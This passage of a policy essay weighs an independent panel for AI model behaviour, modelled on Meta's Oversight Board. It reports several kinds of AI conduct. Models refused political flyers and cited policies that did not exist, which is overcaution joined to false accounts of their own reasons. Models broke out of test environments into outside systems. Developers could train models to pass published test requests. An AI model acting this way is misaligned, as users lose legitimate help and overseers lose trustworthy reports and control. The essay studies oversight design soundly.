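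This pattern may arise because a model that does not know where its user lives is trying to protect them from imprisonment in Thailand. The Board's case law suggests that the model could instead write the flyer and warn about the law, which would protect the user while restricting their speech less.

Some of the refusals are harder to defend. Models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the requested flyer about a leader of a permissive country. As far as the Board could tell, the policies did not exist. It warned that a model's account of its own reasons is not reliable evidence of why it refused, however confident it sounds. A reviewer can ask a human moderator about a decision, or at least read the notes, but even a model's developer may not know why it refused. The Board could not tell whether the differences came from training data, alignment methods, deliberate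 restrictions or a mixture of these.

The study is a first survey based on a small number of prompts, and the Board claims no conclusive finding about any version of a model. The two headline figures are averages over ten models, which could hide large differences between models. Developers may also add instructions and filters to their own chatbots that do not apply to requests made through a business interface.

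The Oversight Board asked developers to build human rights analysis into training and evaluation and to disclose more about both. Its commentary on the results, *An Export We Don’t Want*, called for continuous assessment by independent experts. None of the companies has to reply. Bell (2026) reported in *The Oversight Board Says Leading AI Models Might Be Restricting Free Expression* that the Board has no formal power over the firms it tested, and that Meta had no role in the study, although it included one of Meta's models.

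The findings did enter one public record, a monitor of reported AI harms run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor's entry, *AI Chatbots Amplify Government Censorship, Restricting Global Free Expression* (2026), classes the models' behaviour as a violation of human rights. Software wrote the summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the entry as its official view. A searchable list of incidents is useful, but an entry like this leaves out the developers' side and doesn't settle how the next model should answer.

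### An offer without a taker

The Board had been looking for work outside Meta before the study. In December 2025 its co-chair Paolo Carozza told Engadget that it had held "really preliminary" conversations with other technology companies, and that generative AI was the main reason for their interest. By July 2026, according to Bell, no other company had publicly shown interest. A later Engadget story, summarised in AInauten's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, cites an unnamed source saying that some AI companies have privately signalled they would be open to working with the Board. Meta has so far declined to proceed with the process that would allow this. If this is right, companies' views of the idea are not the only reason none has come forward publicly.

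Yoshino and Lemos want each AI developer to consider an independent body that decides specific cases and publishes reasoned opinions on whether the company has kept to its stated values. They don't propose that developers hire the Board for this. Members would come from around the world, serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for cause. The body would have irrevocable funding, a defined remit and a duty to act. The company would have to respond publicly to both its binding decisions and its advice.

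They also want the body to apply standards that the company cannot change whenever it is convenient. They accept that a company could write these standards itself if it committed to them in advance, and they give Meta's Community Standards as an example. These are a poor example, since Meta rewrote its hate speech rules in January 2025 without asking the Board. A company cannot change human rights law, but the manipulated-media cases suggest that turning that law into a definite rule on a single subject takes years of rulings.

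On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026), the Board argued that any oversight body must have a diverse membership, not work in isolation, and be independent of the companies it oversees. The same day, in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board announced research for the whole industry on moderating social media with language models. Two weeks earlier, in *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) had drawn on her experience as a Board member to assess what AI oversight would require.

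These authors know the subject better than almost anyone, but they have a stake in it, since the Board's funding is secure only through 2028. That does not make their advice wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at features that the Board lacks or has only in part, such as removal only for cause, a protection its trustees do not fully have.

Meanwhile, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. The news agency Report's *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026) describes four levels of oversight: committees within or alongside the companies' boards of directors, outside auditors, systems that monitor models during training and use, and units that check the monitoring. The main concerns are cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The agency's summary includes no role for users' complaints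 or published decisions. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a US-led watchdog that would screen advanced models before release.

Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* defines an ethics board as a collective body that promotes ethical behaviour in an organisation, and treats Meta's Oversight Board as an existing example at an AI company. The definition also covers a committee that advises executives in private, which could be useful without creating any precedent. So the argument for an AI version of the Oversight Board has to rest on what the published cases add.

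### What could carry over

Published reasons would add the most. They would let a developer see how far a ruling was meant to reach, which the facts and verdict alone do not settle, as the example of the mother and her son's messages showed. Language models, unlike a bank of image signatures, can also read reasons. But experiments so far have given models only facts and verdicts, so it is still unknown whether reasons would help them apply past cases better.

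A searchable record is cheap, and the experience of the domain-name panels suggests that it matters more than formal authority. An AI body could also follow WIPO's digest and maintain a short statement of what its rulings have settled, since an engineer preparing a training run is unlikely to read 60 opinions in order.

Meta must answer the Board's recommendations by a deadline, but the two sides often disagree about whether Meta has carried them out. An AI body that also required replies could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on a test before the company replies. For example, instead of asking the company to "improve the handling of political requests", which the two sides could interpret differently, it could ask that the model refuse requests for flyers about any head of state no more often than it refuses requests for flyers about the British king. Both sides could then check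 compliance by comparing refusal rates.

Reported dissent would have a practical use for AI developers that it lacks for platforms, where a post either stays up or comes down. A model can present both sides of a question, ask the user what they intend, or add a warning. If a panel split three to two on whether a model should help, a developer might reasonably train the model to do one of these instead of training it firmly towards the majority's answer. The panel would need to report how many members dissented, unlike the Board, which has a habit of writing only "a minority".

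### How a model's answer differs from a post

When the Board restores a post, it repairs the wrong done to one user. A ruling about a model can do almost nothing for the original user, because by the time a panel rules that a chatbot should have written a protest flyer, the protest is over. Almost the whole value of the ruling lies in how the model treats the next person who asks. The Board's system is weakest at applying its rulings to later cases, and its rule on identical content does not help because hardly any two conversations are identical.

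Only the user and the developer can see a chat. Anybody who sees a post can report it, which is how the Scottish councillor was able to complain about a fake video of herself. People who are refused something will complain, but a person who got help with a scam will not, and the victim will not know that a chatbot was involved. A body that relied on complaints would therefore hear mostly about overcautious models, and its case law could drift towards permissiveness without any member intending it. To publish a case, the panel would also need the user's consent and would have to remove personal details, which might be the ones that decided it.

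Platform and chatbot cases also differ in who is speaking. Meta's rules limit what its users say to one another, so it makes sense to ask whether a restriction on their speech was necessary. A chatbot that declines to write a limerick has not silenced anyone, since its user can still write one. The Board relies on a broader right that includes seeking and receiving information. It also argues that a refusal built into a widely used model passes into every product that other companies build on it, and that their customers may never learn where it came from. That argument gets stronger as more people write with these tools, but it does not establish when a company may decline to have its own product produce something, and no body of rulings has yet worked this out.

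Developers also replace models quickly. One of the refusals the Board quoted came from Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic announced in May 2025, 14 months before the study appeared. The Board acknowledged that "models change frequently". A ruling about one version would often be out of date when it was published, so rulings would need to apply to the behaviour document, which carries over from one model to the next.

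AI models now take actions as well as generate text. In October 2026, researchers from 34 countries signed an open letter after several incidents in which models broke out of poorly secured test environments and got into outside systems. They want the most advanced models isolated from outside networks at first. According to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*, they also want an institution that sets safety standards for the industry and keeps a register, eventually public, of serious incidents. No user complains about such incidents, and the evidence is in the developer's logs. There is also little to weigh against the harm, because nobody has a right to have an AI system break into someone's computer. A body reviewing these incidents would work more like an air crash investigator than a board judging posts.

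The AI researcher Yann LeCun did not sign, and he attributes the incidents mainly to engineering errors. If he is right, a panel's reasons would add little, because everyone already agrees on what the system should have done. Case rulings would be more useful for smaller acts that people disagree about. For example, an agent asked to tidy a shared folder might delete a colleague's old drafts, and reasonable people could differ over whether the instruction allowed that.

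### Objections and replies

The Board takes months over a case, and a developer may release a new model in less time than that. However, questions last longer than models. The reluctance to criticise certain leaders showed up on average across ten models from five companies, and a well-reasoned ruling on it would still be useful a year later. But a board of any design would be the wrong place to turn for a person whom a chatbot is encouraging to hurt themselves tonight, because that person needs the company to act at once.

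Critics of the Board would add that a company can learn little about millions of decisions from a few dozen unusual cases, which is Douek's objection to judging moderation one post at a time. A body that judged AI behaviour would have an advantage here, because it could put the same request to a model a thousand times, changing one fact if it wished, whereas nobody can rerun a moderator's past decision. It could start with one complaint and then measure how common the fault is. It could also write its own requests, as the Board did, and so find reckless answers that nobody complains about. This seems to be the best reply to any of the objections, though it would make the body partly a testing laboratory, and the body would still depend on the developer for a fair sample of real requests.

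A company may also want such a body mainly as cover. The coalition that called on the Board's members to resign in 2025 wrote, as Engadget reported, that Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight". In March 2026 Turner, writing for Meta, called the same Board "an industry-leading model of independent oversight" that regulators and policymakers were increasingly looking to. An AI developer could likewise cite its own board when a legislature proposes binding rules. Yoshino and Lemos respond that legislation is necessary but slow, and that a board should work alongside it. The public record also helps, because much of what critics know about Meta's refusals comes from the Board's rulings and Meta's compulsory replies. Neither safeguard works if the company can easily abandon its board. A developer that had promised a regulator to keep its board would find that harder than Meta would.

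The last objection is that a developer might accept a ruling in good faith and still be unable to carry it out. Models can apply written policies erratically, and past cases can mislead them, as Yao and colleagues found. Training a model to criticise kings might also make it readier to write abuse about private people. Human moderators are unreliable too, as Meta's repeated mistakes with slurs show. A model's failures are at least easy to count, but they still have to be fixed, and no published experiment has shown a model in public use following an outside panel's ruling.

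### One dispute, from complaint to changed behaviour

Suppose a Thai student in Melbourne asks a chatbot for a flyer criticising Thailand's king, to hand out at a peaceful protest. The model refuses, citing a policy against criticising named leaders. Her flatmate asks the same model for a flyer against King Charles and gets one. The student sends both conversations to an independent panel whose decisions the developer has agreed to follow.

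The panel first finds out whether the refusal happened by chance. Developers build some randomness into models' answers, as Caputo explains, so one try proves little. If the model refuses this request a third of the time and each try is independent, there is about a 30 per cent chance that it will answer three times in a row (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔). A developer that checked the complaint three times could then honestly report that it had found nothing wrong. With ten tries, the chance of missing the fault falls below 2 per cent. The panel therefore varies the leader, the country the user mentions and the purpose of the flyer, and runs each version of the request many times.

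The panel then asks the developer for an explanation. The developer replies that it has no such policy and suspects the behaviour came from its training data. The panel cannot test this but rules anyway, because the user's position is the same whatever the cause.

What the developer must do depends on how the panel words its ruling. If the panel holds only that the model must treat all leaders alike, the developer could comply by refusing to write flyers about any of them. If it holds that the model must always write political flyers, the model would have to write one calling for a leader's murder. A better holding would be that the model should write peaceful criticism of any public official, and may warn about legal danger but not refuse because of it. One member dissents because she thinks the model should refuse a user who says they are in Bangkok, since the danger there is real and a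 warning is easy to ignore. The panel remarked that a warning would be enough in Bangkok too, but this is not part of its holding because the case involved no such user.

| Step | What already exists | What no one has yet shown |
|---|---|---|
| The student sends in her conversation | The Board takes appeals through a website | That people would hand over enough private chats, including ones where the model was too helpful |
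| The panel reruns the request with changes | The Board's study compared ten countries on a small scale | That results from a test match what ordinary users get |
| The developer explains the refusal | Meta gives the Board its reasons for each decision | That a developer can reliably find the cause |
| The panel publishes its ruling, reasons and dissent | The Board and the domain-name panels do this | That panels can reach consistent rulings on models |
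| The developer changes its behaviour document and its model | Developers train on written principles, and past cases shift models' decisions in experiments | That an outside ruling changes a model in public use as intended, without side effects |
| The panel tests the changed model | The panel can reuse its earlier requests | That a developer would delay a release because of a failed test |
| The next model follows the ruling | Behaviour documents carry over from model to model | That the behaviour survives new training |

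The test of the changed model needs requests the panel did not rule on. It should include the murder flyer, to check that the model has not become too willing to comply, a limerick about a living head of state whose country did not come up in the case, and criticism of the developer's own chief executive. If the panel publishes all its requests, the developer can train the model to pass those and little else, so the panel has to keep some secret. This conflicts with a promise to publish everything, and the panel would have to explain the exception in the ruling.
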